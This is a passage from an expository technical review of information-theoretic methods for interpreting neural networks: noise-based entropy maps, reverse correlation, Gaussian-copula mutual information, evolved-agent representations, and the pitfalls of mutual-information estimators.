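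The normalisation guarantees this result, so it is a check of the code more than evidence about the method. It also applies only when a whole layer changes scale. Rescaling a single ReLU unit still changes the scores, as it does when the noise is in the hidden layer. For example, if two ReLU units copy two positive inputs, x1 and x2, the inputs start with equal scores. If the second unit's activity then becomes ten times larger, that unit dominates the distance and the scores differ by 3.32 bits.

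Calibration also changes what a layer's total score measures. In the linear case, the total is lowest when the layer responds equally strongly to every pixel, and it rises as the response becomes more uneven. For example, a layer that outputs x1 and 0.1·x2 scores 2.34 bits more "discarding" than one that copies x1 and x2, even though both are reversible. If the next layer multiplies the weak signal by ten, the score drops back by 2.34 bits. A score that rises with depth may therefore mean that the network responds to fewer and fewer parts of the input, but it doesn't prove that later layers could not recover the rest.

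### What the noise model assumes

Guan and colleagues assume that the words are independent given s, so that the entropy of the sentence is the sum of the entropies of its words. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, the revised version that Ma and colleagues published in 2022, states that pixels are not independent and assumes only that the noise is. The assumption of independent noise matters whenever a layer combines its inputs. A unit that adds x1 and x2 gives the same output if x1 rises by 5 and x2 falls by 5, so its output carries no information about the difference between them. Independent noise almost never produces changes that cancel out in this way, so the optimiser can't detect that this information is missing. The adding unit gets the same calibrated score as a layer that copies both inputs.

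The learned level approximates the uncertainty about x1 for an observer who already knows x2. With input noise of 0.1, a unit that copies x1 carried 3.33 bits about x1, and the adding unit carried 0.49 bits. The learned levels for x1 differ by only half a bit between the two units.

Ma and colleagues use the example of a sum of pixels to motivate a companion measure, the reconstruction uncertainty. They train a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the image from the layer's activity, and take the entropy of the rebuilt pixels under noise. With a sum, every pixel contributes to the activity but none can be recovered. In a patch of blue sky, the layer may ignore a pixel that the decoder can still fill in from its neighbours. Reconstruction uncertainty handles both cases, but it depends on how good the decoder is.

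For words, the noise is also restricted to the same size in all K directions of the word's vector, so two layers can have the same σ even if one has lost part of the vector. If K = 4, a layer that uses only one of the four numbers, with a weight of 2, has the same σ as a layer that uses all four with weights of 1, since 2² = 4 × 1².

The squared distance in the loss stands in for a likelihood. In a deterministic layer, the only inputs compatible with s are those that produce exactly s. Guan and colleagues instead assume that an input becomes less probable, following a bell curve, as the hidden activity it produces moves away from s. This amounts to assuming equal Gaussian noise on every hidden unit, as in a Gaussian channel, although the method injects no noise there. The distance also weights a unit that determines the output the same as one that later layers never use.

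*Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) defends the distance with a Lipschitz condition, under which the output changes by at most κ times as much as the activity. A small change in activity then leaves the output nearly unchanged, so the noisy inputs still count as the same object. The argument is convincing when κ is small, but it doesn't rule out a large change in activity that also leaves the output unchanged. In that case, the method would show the layer depending on something that has no effect on the result.

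The noisy inputs are also unlike the network's training data. An image with independent noise on each pixel looks like static, and a noisy word vector usually matches no word. A reader of H(Xi|s) would probably want to know which other words could replace the original without changing s. If the noise is too small to reach any other word's vector, the measurement can't show this, and the score can be high even if the layer still distinguishes the word from all the alternatives.

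Finally, each score applies to only one input. The unit that outputs x − 1 when x is above 1 has a learned noise level of 0.55 at x = 0 and 0.1 at x = 2, where it is just a copying unit. Claims based on one sentence may therefore not hold for others. Repeating the optimisation on many inputs addresses this, and Guan and colleagues define a measure for a whole corpus as the average over hidden states.

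### Results for language networks

The clearest test uses a task whose solution is known. Guan and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, to reverse random sequences of the letters a, b, c and d. The network also had an attention mechanism, which let it look up earlier items while writing its answer, and it reached 81.21% test accuracy. The researchers then measured which inputs the last hidden layer retained at each step.

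In one example, at the third step of writing the answer, the activity mainly retained c and b, the letters most recently fed back into the network, together with a, b and c from the original sequence. This fits a plausible algorithm, in which the network uses the latest letters to look up their neighbours in the original and so finds the next one, a. Guan and colleagues compared the map with three others:

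- a gradient map, which averages the absolute derivatives over each word's vector
- a perturbation method from image research, which searches for the parts of the input that can change without much effect
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer

The gradient map, integrated gradients (a refinement of it) and the perturbation map showed the same reversal, but less sharply. LRP showed no clear pattern. The ranking of methods is based on how the maps look. The gradient map came close, as the linear case would suggest.

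The difference was larger across layers. For a four-layer LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the learned noise levels showed each layer retaining less than the one before. The perturbation maps were similar but noisier, and gradients and LRP gave no consistent trend. In a related example, the third layer stood out in the gradient map only because its parameters were large. But the gradient baseline was not normalised, while the noise method divides by the layer's variance. Dividing the gradients by the same variance might have removed much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't show how much the learned noise contributes.

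Guan and colleagues also varied a penalty on large weights while training a small transformer on the same reviews. With the strongest penalty, the last hidden layer retained only the word "rare" from a review that mentions a "rare bird" with "more than enough charm". With half that penalty, it also retained "charm", but still not "memorable". They suggest that developers can use the measurement to tell when a penalty is too strong. Checking accuracy on held-out reviews would reveal the same problem with less computation, though it wouldn't show which words the network had dropped.

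Their broadest experiment compared four network designs, of which only BERT had learned from a large body of text before training on the task. A CNN, or convolutional network, applies the same small filter to every stretch of words.

| Network | Accuracy on film reviews | What the last hidden state retained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | Mostly meaningful words, such as "film", "little" and "comedy" |
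| LSTM | 84.9% | Runs of neighbouring words, with many words like "and" and "the" |
| Transformer | 82.5% | A few separate words, often uninformative ones |
| CNN | 82.0% | Runs of neighbouring words, with many uninformative ones |

The lists of frequent words come from 100 sampled reviews. In one sentence traced through the layers, BERT dropped "to" and "it" early and "enough" late, and kept "charm" and "memorable" to the end. The LSTM concentrated on the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable". Guan and colleagues attribute BERT's accuracy to its ability to discard meaningless words early. The pattern fits that explanation, but BERT also differs from the other networks in size and training text, and nobody tested whether forcing another network to drop those words would make it more accurate.

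They then asked which attributes of a word a layer retains. For "unhappiness", they compared the probability of the exact word, given s, with the average probability of the words in a category such as negative emotion. A small gap is supposed to mean that the layer retains the category more than the word. The gap narrowed with depth in all four networks, and it was smallest for negative emotion in all but the transformer.

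This result looks weaker when the gap is written as a formula. If the probabilities come from the learned bell curve, as the paper's approximation implies, the gap equals the average squared distance between "unhappiness" and the category's words, divided by 2σ². The distances depend only on the input word vectors, so a layer can change only σ, which scales every category's gap by the same factor. The order of the categories is therefore fixed before the first layer, and the gap narrows only because σ grows with depth, which was already an earlier finding.

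During training, the information that the LSTM's layers retained first rose and then fell, while BERT's changed little except in the last few layers. This rise and fall resembles the compression that some researchers report from other measurements. As with those measurements, a change in how unevenly a layer responds would produce the same pattern.

### Results for image networks

Ma and colleagues examined nine networks: AlexNet, two versions of VGG, three residual networks (ResNets, in which connections skip over blocks of layers), and three autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. The deeper networks generally discarded more than the shallow ones by both measures. The image classifiers and the autoencoders had similar scores, although only the autoencoders are trained to preserve the whole image. This may be because the score depends on how unevenly a layer uses its pixels,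 and a network can use them unevenly and still reproduce the image well.

Their most persuasive experiment removes information at a known place in the network. They gave a ResNet an extra block that compressed all the channels into eight and expanded them again, with no skip connection around it. After training, the altered networks usually discarded more information than the originals, and the score jumped at the added block, as a sound measure should when information is really lost.

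Ma and colleagues test whether a network discards the right things by subtracting the average entropy of the object's pixels from that of the background's pixels. They call the difference concentration. In the linear case, the constant λ cancels out, which makes the difference more trustworthy than either average. Compared with AlexNet, the VGG networks gave more weight to the background in their early layers and to the bird in their late ones. In the revised version, the more accurate networks usually had higher concentration. The measure depends on the background being irrelevant, and Ma and colleagues exclude tasks where it isn't.

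Pruning a VGG-16, which means deleting weights to make the network smaller, lowered its information discarding but left its reconstruction uncertainty and concentration about the same. The researchers suggest that the pruned network may be more sensitive to noise because it has become worse at ignoring redundant pixels. High information discarding can be desirable, despite its name, because a network that ignores irrelevant pixels should score high on it. *Verifiability and Predictability* (2019) applies the measure to point clouds, which describe an object's shape as a set of points in space, and uses a separate noise level for each point.

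### From single words to phrases

A noise level for each word can't show how words combine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the method in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* for a visual tool called DeepNLPVis. Each layer of a language network has a separate hidden state for each word position, and these states gradually take in information from other words. Li and colleagues measure how much of every input word each state retains, which gives a list of scores for each position. The tool groups neighbouring positions with similar lists into a phrase. In one example, "a good movie" formed a group by the seventh layer.

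They also measure how much information passes from one position to another between adjacent layers. In a review where "n't" and "good" were separated, information passed from "n't" to "good", and the contribution of "good" turned negative at the sixth layer. This comes closer to describing a computation than a list of retained words does, but it also assumes that the noise on different words is independent, which is least plausible for phrases.

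To measure how a word contributes to the final answer, Li and colleagues add noise to the word's hidden state instead of the input and record the average change in the prediction score. The word counted against the class if the noise raises the score, and in favour if the noise lowers it. They use this to explain errors. In one case, a network filed a business story under science and technology because it associated "google" with technology, even though "ipo" was in the same text.

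However, the formula is flawed because if the score depends linearly on the hidden state, positive and negative noise cancel, and the average change is zero however much the word matters. The sign of the average change therefore comes from the curvature of the score. For example, when a network is already almost certain, noise in nearly any direction lowers the score. Removing the word and running the network again would be a more direct test. The calculation is also slow enough that Li and colleagues run it for the whole training set before anyone uses the tool.

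### Counting what a student network learns

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It often works better than training on the raw data. In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) used noise levels to investigate why. They divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid and learned one noise level for each cell. A cell counts as a "visual concept" if its entropy is below the background average by more than a threshold, usually 0.2. Despite the name, a concept here is a patch of the image that the layer depends on unusually strongly, so two neighbouring patches of the same wing count as two concepts.

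For VGG-16 and bird photographs, the first fully connected layer of a network trained on the raw data had an average of 22.5 such cells on the bird, compared with 29.6 for a student and 34.0 for its teacher. When the teacher had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, the student's count rose to 43.8. The teacher's extra training images may therefore explain much of the student's advantage, and distillation may mainly transfer that advantage from teacher to student.

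The pattern also has exceptions. For ResNet-152, the deepest network tested, the student had slightly fewer cells on the bird than the network trained on raw data at all three layers measured. The researchers also expected students to learn their concepts faster and with fewer detours. Most comparisons supported this, but several with the shallow networks AlexNet and VGG-11 did not.

Zhang and colleagues renamed the cells "knowledge points" and extended the work to point clouds, sentiment and question answering. They also tried teachers of different sizes. In every case below, the student is VGG-11 and the counts are averages per bird photograph.

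| Teacher | Cells on the bird | Cells in the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 11.5 |
| VGG-11 | 34.1 | 8.9 |
| VGG-16 | 37.1 | 11.5 |
| VGG-19 | 41.4 | 8.7 |

The count on the bird rises with the size of the teacher, while the count in the background has no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues limit their explanation to students that imitate a teacher's hidden activity. A student that imitates only the teacher's final answers learns little about how the teacher represents an image. The researchers expect this student to benefit instead because confident answers steer its training towards the easier examples.

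## Randomising the stimulus to find which unit carries which feature

A noise level for each pixel shows which parts of an image a layer is sensitive to, but not which properties. A layer that depends on the pixels around a mouth may be responding to the shape of the lips, their colour or a smile. To tell these apart, a researcher can generate stimuli from named features, setting each feature at random and independently of the others, then record each unit's activation and tabulate its mutual information with each feature.

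Suppose the stimuli are discs that are red or blue and large or small, with a coin flip for each feature. Four units might give these values, in bits:

| The unit outputs 1 for | Colour | Size | Both features together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red discs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red discs, with an error one time in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Discs that are red and large | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Discs that are red or large, but not both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

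The last two rows are the AND and XOR gates again. The XOR row shows that a unit can depend on both features even when both single-feature columns are zero. Since the features are independent, the single-feature values in a row never add up to more than the joint value. With correlated features they can, because the sum then counts the same information twice.

The method works better on single units or small groups than on whole layers, because a whole layer usually responds differently to every image and would get the maximum score for every visible feature. Even for a single unit, the estimate has to ignore very fine differences in activity.

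### Reverse correlation

The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long used random stimuli to find out what a cell responds to. In reverse correlation, they show an animal flickering white noise and average the frames that came just before the cell fired. Pixels with no effect average out to grey, pixels that excite the cell come out bright, and pixels that inhibit it come out dark. If the cell's response is a weighted sum of the pixels, this average is proportional to the weights. The same procedure works with a person's answers in place of a cell's activity, and the average is then called a classification image.

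A related method, Bubbles, shows a picture through small, randomly placed holes to find which parts have to be visible. In *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 such trials in which one person looked for faces. They measured the information between how much of the left eye was visible and the activity at an electrode on the scalp. New information about the eye arrived in two waves, starting 84 and 132 milliseconds after the picture appeared. *Tracing the Flow of Perceptual Features in an Algorithmic Brain Network* (2015) gives the full table of information between each stimulus feature and each source of brain activity at each moment.

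Reverse correlation also works on artificial networks. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (2021) compares people with two networks trained to tell male from female faces. VGG-Face, which was pretrained to identify individuals, produced classification images that resembled those of people. AlexNet, which was pretrained to classify objects, reached 89.3% accuracy on the new task, but its classification images were unrelated to the human ones, with a correlation of −0.04.

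An average can reveal only effects that go in one direction. If a unit responds to both very dark and very bright values of a pixel, the two cancel and the pixel averages to grey. Mutual information can in principle detect this kind of response, but some ways of estimating it may miss it.

### Estimating the table with a Gaussian copula

Ince and others at the University of Glasgow use an estimator that is fast enough for tables with thousands of values. For one feature and one unit, recorded over N stimuli, it works as follows:

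1. Rank the N values of the feature from lowest to highest, and rank the N activities of the unit separately.
2. Divide each rank by N + 1, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each fraction with its normal score, the point on a standard bell curve that has this fraction of the curve to its left. With nine stimuli, the lowest value becomes −1.28, the middle one 0 and the highest 1.28.
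4. Calculate the correlation r between the two sets of normal scores.
5. Convert it to bits with the formula for two bell-curve variables:

I = −½ log2(1 − r²)

For r = 0.8, this gives −½ log2(0.36) = 0.74 bits, the same as a Gaussian channel whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.75. Halving the correlation to 0.4 reduces the information to 0.13 bits, about a sixth as much.

The first three steps change the spacing of the values but not their order, and mutual information doesn't depend on the spacing. Doubling a unit's weights therefore leaves its score unchanged, whereas it would change the score if a researcher injected fixed noise into a hidden layer. A unit's highest activity also counts the same however extreme it is. These steps leave only the relation between the two rankings, which statisticians call the copula.

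The formula in step 5 treats this relation as Gaussian. If it isn't, then apart from sampling error the estimate is too low. Mutual information is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy. The separate entropies are known because step 3 has already given each variable a Gaussian distribution. For the joint entropy, the formula uses the Gaussian value, which is the largest possible for a given correlation, so it subtracts too much.

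The true mutual information can be much larger than the Gaussian estimate. If x follows a bell curve centred on zero and a unit outputs y = x², the highest outputs come from both the highest and the lowest values of x. The correlation r is therefore zero and the estimate is 0 bits, although y determines x except for its sign. If x instead takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 with equal probability, its square is either 1 or 9 and carries exactly 1 bit about x. Ince and colleagues give the same warning for |x| with added noise. Reverse correlation also misses such relations. A researcher who suspects one can add |x| to the table as a separate feature, or use an estimator that makes no Gaussian assumption but needs more data.

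The method extends to features made of several numbers, such as a position in space, by using the covariances of all the normal scores. For features with a few categories, such as a facial expression, it fits a separate bell curve to the activity in each category and subtracts the average entropy of these curves from the entropy of the activity across all categories.

Large tables produce high values by chance. With 1,000 units and 20 features there are 20,000 values, and about 200 of them would pass a test with a 1% error rate even if no unit carried any feature. To correct for this, Ince and colleagues shuffle the stimulus labels many times, record the highest value in the whole table each time, and accept only values above the 99th percentile of these maxima. For a network, the researcher has to shuffle whole stimuli to keep the correlations between units intact.

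### The face experiment

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) made the most detailed use of this method on a deep network in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*. They wanted full control over the stimuli, so they generated every face from a statistical model instead of collecting photographs. The model, built from 3D scans of 872 people, separates the effects of age, sex and ethnicity from the remaining variation, which makes up a person's identity. It describes identity with two lists of coefficients, one for the 3D shape of the face and one for its texture, meaning the colours of the skin. Setting these coefficients at random produces the face of a new person.

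They created 500 random variants for each combination of two sexes and two ethnicities, which gave 2,000 identities. They rendered each identity at three ages and with seven expressions, and varied both the face's rotation and the lighting over five angles around each of two axes, for a total of 26.25 million images. They trained a 10-layer ResNet to recognise the identities using 60% of the images, with random changes of scale and position, and it classified over 99.9% of the remaining images correctly.

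They then added Gaussian noise to the coefficients of two of the identities, at 0.8 times the size of the coefficients. The noisy images are still faces, which makes this different from adding noise to pixels. For each of the two identities, they made 10,000 versions with noise in the shape and 10,000 with noise in the texture.

The network recognised every face with a noisy shape, but its accuracy dropped by about 55% when the texture was noisy. To people, by contrast, a noisy shape looks like a slightly different person, while a noisy texture doesn't seem to change who the person is. Xu and colleagues then made the shape noise five times larger than the variation that defines an identity. The faces looked grotesque, but the network still recognised 97% of the first person's faces and 94% of the second's.

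#### What the output depends on

To find which parts of the face mattered, Xu and colleagues used the Gaussian-copula estimate to measure the mutual information between the output unit for the correct identity and every point on the face's surface and every pixel of its texture. For the first person, the shape around the jaw line, mouth and forehead mattered, as did the texture around the mouth. For the second, the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead mattered. For each person, the same features mattered at all five viewing angles.

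These maps may be incomplete because the Gaussian copula estimator misses symmetric relations. The noise varies each feature around its value for the correct person, and an output unit that recognises this person could well be most active at that value and less active on both sides of it, for instance when the jaw is wider or narrower. The maps reliably show only features that raise the output when changed in one direction and lower it when changed in the other.

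#### What the hidden layer carries

Xu and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer. They combined its units into principal components, the directions in which the layer's activity varies most, and measured the first six instead of single units. These six accounted for only 26% to 30% of the variation, so the results don't cover most of what happens in the layer.

When the shape varied, faces seen from the same angle produced more similar activity in the layer than faces seen from different angles, but when the texture varied, the angle made no clear difference. The layer therefore still carried information about the viewing angle when the shape varied, although the features that drove the output were the same from every angle.

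The six components carried information about many parts of the face, including parts that were unimportant for the output. To pick out the relevant ones, Xu and colleagues calculated how much of the information about a feature S the hidden component L and the output R have in common:

redundancy = I(S;L) + I(S;R) − I(S;L,R)

If L and R both copy a coin flip S, the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For the first person, the features shared with the output appeared mainly in the second component for shape and the first for texture. For the second person, they appeared mainly in the second component for shape and the third for texture.

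Xu and colleagues go further than their evidence when they describe these as the features that the network uses for its decision. Redundancy has no direction either, so the earlier unit that copied x1 but had an output weight of zero would also score high. Removing a component and checking whether the output still follows the feature would be a direct test, and an easy one here because the output is a weighted sum of this layer's activity.

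The formula also subtracts the information about S that only a component and the output together reveal from the information they share. If R is the XOR of two independent coin flips, S and L, the redundancy is −1 bit, because only L and R together reveal S. When both kinds of information are present, they partly cancel.

#### Comparing networks with people

The group returned to the question of shape and texture in Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*. This time 14 people saw sets of six random faces, picked the one most like a colleague they knew, and rated the similarity. Five networks with the same basic design had been trained on about 3 million generated faces, each network with a different goal. The researchers predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of the activity in each network's most compressed layer, then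 measured the mutual information between predictions and ratings.

A network trained to redraw each face from the front, whatever the angle of the original, predicted the ratings best. Networks trained to name the person did worse. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more of its information it shared with the shape coefficients. Texture coefficients couldn't predict the ratings at all. This fits the earlier finding that people rely more on shape than a network trained to name faces does.

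However, a much simpler model, a weighted sum of the main patterns in the raw pixels, came close to the best network. The information was therefore easy to extract before any hidden layer had processed the image, which limits the conclusions about deep networks. Daube and colleagues also fitted the weights to human ratings, so the result doesn't show that the network itself uses this information.

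### Correlated features and missing features

Even in the face experiment, the features in the table were not fully independent. The researchers varied the coefficients independently, but each one moves many points of the face at once. A point on the jaw can therefore share information with the output simply because it moves with the mouth. Listing coefficients instead would make the maps easier to interpret causally but harder to read as parts of a face.

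The problem is worse with natural data. In *Opening the black box of neural nets*, Roxlo and Reece (2018) trained a network to separate a hypothetical particle, the stop, from the ordinary products of particle collisions. They compared its hidden units with mT2, a quantity physicists designed for the same task. Calculating mT2 requires searching through every way of dividing the missing momentum between two unseen particles. One unit in the second layer scored 0.31 with mT2 and only 0.13 with the missing momentum itself, on a scale where 1 means each variable determines the other.

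Roxlo and Reece looked for the inputs that activated the unit most and found that a weighted sum of five input variables described it fairly well. The unit was active when the missing momentum was large and the two detected leptons (electrons or muons) pointed away from it. Those events usually also have a high mT2, so the unit shared information with mT2 and seemed to have learned something like it, even though it didn't perform the search used to calculate mT2.

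One remedy is conditional mutual information, written I(F;T|G), the information that a unit T shares with a feature F once another feature G is known. Ince and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and a response that depended only on the first, plus noise. The response shared 0.14 bits with the second feature, but conditioning on the first reduced this to zero. When the response depended on both features, 0.11 bits remained after conditioning.

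Conditioning works less well when features nearly always occur together. If two features are identical in every stimulus, then after conditioning on one, the other adds no information about the unit. Both therefore look irrelevant, even if the unit depends entirely on their shared value. Setting the features independently avoids this problem but may produce combinations that were absent from the network's training data.

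Neither remedy helps with a feature that is missing from the list. Daube and colleagues mention a network that recognised horses by a watermark on the horse photographs. A table with a column for "horse" and none for "watermark" would make a unit that responds to the watermark look like a horse detector, and conditioning on breed or colour would not correct this. If the missing feature is independent of the listed ones, its effect looks like noise instead. A partial check is to hold all the listed features fixed and vary everything else. If the unit's activity still changes a lot, the list is missing something important. The check doesn't identify the missing feature, though, and it can't detect features that the generator never varies.

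### Information beyond what the sensors supply

Conditioning can also separate what a network remembers from what it currently sees. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, use it to define a stricter sense of representation. A camera's memory chip shares a lot of information with the scene in front of it, but they don't want to count this, because the camera only stores what arrives at its sensor. For an environment E, internal states M and sensor states S, they define

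R = I(E;M|S)

R is the information that the internal states carry about the environment when the current sensor reading is known. In a feedforward network whose sensors are its full input, the input determines every hidden unit, so R is always zero. The measure makes sense only for networks with some form of memory.

R includes information that a unit carries only in combination with the sensors, so it can be larger than I(E;M). In a small example, a block appears twice, each time on the left or right at random. The feature is whether it changed sides, and the sensor shows only its current position. A unit that copies the current position has an R of 0, and a unit that records whether the block changed sides has an R of 1 bit. A unit that remembers the previous position also has an R of 1 bit, even though on its own it carries no information about the change.

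Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a simple game. An agent moving left and right along the bottom of a grid has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones as they fall diagonally towards it. It has four sensors with a gap in the middle, so most single readings are ambiguous and the agent has to remember earlier ones. The agent was controlled by either a neural network with flexible wiring or a Markov Brain, whose units are either on or off and pass signals through logic gates. Each network had ten hidden units. Both kinds evolved by random mutation and selection over 10,000 generations, in 200 separate runs for each kind.

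The grid has 1,600 possible states, which the researchers reduced to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor detects the block, whether the block is left or right of the agent, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. They admit this list reflects their own view of what matters. The first feature depends only on the sensors, so its R at the same moment is zero by definition.

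Average R rose over the generations in both kinds of network and ended higher in the Markov Brains. The Markov Brains also played better: a perfect one evolved in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural network made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. Tables of R by feature and unit showed that some units specialised in one feature while others carried several. In both kinds of network, the internal states carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the present one, which is plausible because an agent needs at least two readings to see which way a block is moving.

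Whether R predicts success is less clear. R and performance had a correlation of 0.55 across the final Markov Brains, but −0.10 across the neural networks, which is not a reliable relation. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks form memories less easily, but part of the gap may come from the measurement. They reduced the neural networks' continuous activity to two values, above or below zero, which can only lower R. They argue that the rounding introduces no bias, but this holds only for very fine steps. The Markov Brains lost no information because their units already have only two values.

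### Smearing across units and across concepts

Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, used the same kind of table to study how neatly a network stores information. They evolved three kinds of controller for a similar game: Markov Brains, simple recurrent networks (which feed their hidden activity back in at the next step), and LSTMs. They did 400 runs of each kind and analysed only the perfect players: 154 Markov Brains, 130 recurrent networks and 64 LSTMs. The features, which they call concepts, were the block's size, position and direction. Each value M(c,i) in the table is the information that unit i carries about concept c, given the sensors.

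They define two kinds of smearing, both based on the smaller of two values:

- Smearing across concepts means that one unit carries several concepts. For each unit, take every pair of concepts, keep the smaller of the two values, and add these up over all pairs and units.
- Smearing across units means that several units carry the same concept. For each concept, do the same with every pair of units.

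For example, a unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about position contributes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits to the smearing across concepts. A unit with 1 bit about size and nothing else contributes zero. (The symbols S_N and S_C have opposite meanings in the paper's text and in its equations, so the formulas are the safer guide.)

By both measures, the Markov Brains had the least smearing and the recurrent networks the most. To test robustness, Hintze and colleagues replaced each sensor reading with a random one at a given probability and had every player repeat the game 20 times at each noise level. The Markov Brains were the most robust and the recurrent networks the least. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make a network vulnerable to noise.

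The evidence linking smearing to robustness is thin, because the line Hintze and colleagues draw between them runs through only three points, the averages of the three kinds of network. These networks also differ in their wiring and in whether their units are on-off or continuous, and either difference could explain the result. Comparing more and less smeared networks of the same kind would be more convincing. Hintze and colleagues point out that they evolved their networks, so the findings may not carry over to networks trained in the usual way.

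Smearing across units doesn't always indicate fragility. If ten units all store the same bit about the block's size, they form 45 pairs, so the smearing across units is 45 bits. Yet the network would survive the loss of any nine of those units, provided that later stages could read the remaining one. Two units that reveal the size only in combination, as in an XOR, have a smearing of zero even though both are needed. A table of single units can't show such combinations. Marstaller and colleagues note that finding the best combination would require a search through groups of units, and even ten units form 1,023 possible groups.

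## Estimating the information and recognising a bad estimate

Estimators that can detect the relations the Gaussian copula misses need more data, and their results depend heavily on how the researcher sets them up. For one small tanh network, researchers have found that the information about the input falls during training, that it mostly doesn't fall, or that it stays at 12 bits in most layers, depending only on how they divided the activity into bins.

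Two limits help to identify a bad estimate. Information about a feature can't exceed the feature's entropy, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes, so any estimate above that is wrong. If a data set of N equally likely inputs stands for all possible inputs, I(X;T) can't exceed log2 N, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 images. An estimate at this limit may reflect only the size of the data set.

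### Binning

The simplest estimator is binning, which Marrow and colleagues used for effective information. For a feature such as an image's class, calculating mutual information requires only counting how often each bin occurs with each class.

Binning can go wrong in both directions. Wide bins merge activities that the unit keeps apart, which lowers the estimate. Narrow bins contain few samples each, which raises it. Suppose that a unit ignores the class, so the true information is zero. By chance, some bins will still contain more samples of one class than of another, and the formula counts every such imbalance as information. For a feature with a values, a unit with b bins and N samples, the average excess is about

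(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With 10 classes, 30 bins and 1,000 samples, this gives 0.19 bits, enough to make an irrelevant unit look slightly informative.

If the researcher bins two such units jointly, there are 900 cells, and the formula gives an excess of 5.8 bits. That is above the maximum of 3.32 bits because the formula holds only when there are many samples for each combination of class and cell, and here 1,000 samples have to cover 9,000 combinations. If the activity is spread evenly over the cells, the real excess is about 2.5 bits, so two units unrelated to the class would seem to carry three quarters of the information about it.

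Ten units with 30 bins each have about 590 trillion joint cells. Nearly every sample then has a cell to itself, and the estimate nearly equals the full entropy of the class, even if the units carry no information about it.

### Estimating from distances

Kernel density estimation replaces the bins with bell curves. The researcher centres a bell curve of a chosen width on each recorded activity and treats their average as the distribution of the layer's activity. If the data set stands for all possible inputs and the width equals the standard deviation s of the added noise, this is exactly the distribution of the noisy activity. Its entropy has no simple formula, but Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, use an upper bound that two of them had derived earlier:

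I(X;T + Z) ≤ −(1/N) Σi log2 [ (1/N) Σj exp(−‖ti − tj‖² / 2s²) ]

Here ti is the layer's activity for input i. The inner sum counts the inputs whose activity lies close to ti. If all N inputs produce the same activity, the bound is 0 bits. If their activity forms two tight clusters of equal size, far apart, the bound is 1 bit. If no two inputs produce activity that is close together, the bound is log2 N bits. Replacing 2s² with 8s² gives a lower bound, so the researcher can compare the two bounds to see how much the approximation matters.

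The calculation needs the distance between every pair of inputs, about 50 million distances for 10,000 images. Wide layers are a bigger problem. Suppose two inputs differ by 0.5 in every unit and s² is 0.1, the value Saxe and colleagues chose. The pair contributes 0.29 to the inner sum in a layer with one unit, but about 10⁻¹¹ in a layer with 20. This drop is partly correct, since independent noise on each of many units does leave the inputs easy to tell apart. But if such small contributions bring the estimate to log2 N for every wide layer, it can't be used to rank them.

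Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt the width to the data. For each sample, the researcher measures the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 2. Short distances mean the samples are dense and the entropy is low. In a layer with d units, the estimated entropy is d times the average of log2 r, plus terms that depend only on d, k and the number of samples N.

This works well in a few dimensions unless samples coincide, which makes r zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Saxe and colleagues therefore add 10⁻¹⁶ to every distance. Suppose that in a layer of three units, one input in a hundred moves from a distance of 0.01 to a distance of exactly zero. The estimated entropy then drops by 1.4 bits, an amount that depends on the arbitrary constant. Saturated tanh units produce many such near-duplicates. A falling estimate does show that activities are merging,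 but the number of bits means little.

Distance-based estimators can fail completely in many dimensions. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues tested them on 5,000 pairs of images with known mutual information. They drew correlated normal variables, whose mutual information has an exact formula, and turned them into pictures of rectangles or blurred spots. The variables could be recovered exactly from each picture, so the conversion didn't change the mutual information. Two kernel estimators and two nearest-neighbour estimators all failed on images of 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers then trained autoencoders to compress each image into a few numbers. On the compressed images, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator came closest to the known values.

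Compression can also discard the information being estimated. Butakov and colleagues prove that principal component analysis can reduce the information about a variable from any amount to zero. For example, if images vary a lot in brightness but a faint mark determines their class, the first component keeps the brightness and may lose the mark.

### Estimating with noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues designed an estimator for networks that have Gaussian noise in every hidden layer. For one layer, it works as follows:

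1. Run each of n inputs through the network once, and record the layer's activity before adding that layer's own noise.
2. Centre a bell curve with the known width of the noise on each recorded activity. Draw random points from the average of these curves and use them to calculate its entropy, which approximates h(T).
3. Run a single input through the network many times. The noise in earlier layers gives a slightly different activity each time. Repeat step 2 on these activities to get the entropy that remains when the input is known.
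4. Do this for every input, and subtract the average from h(T).

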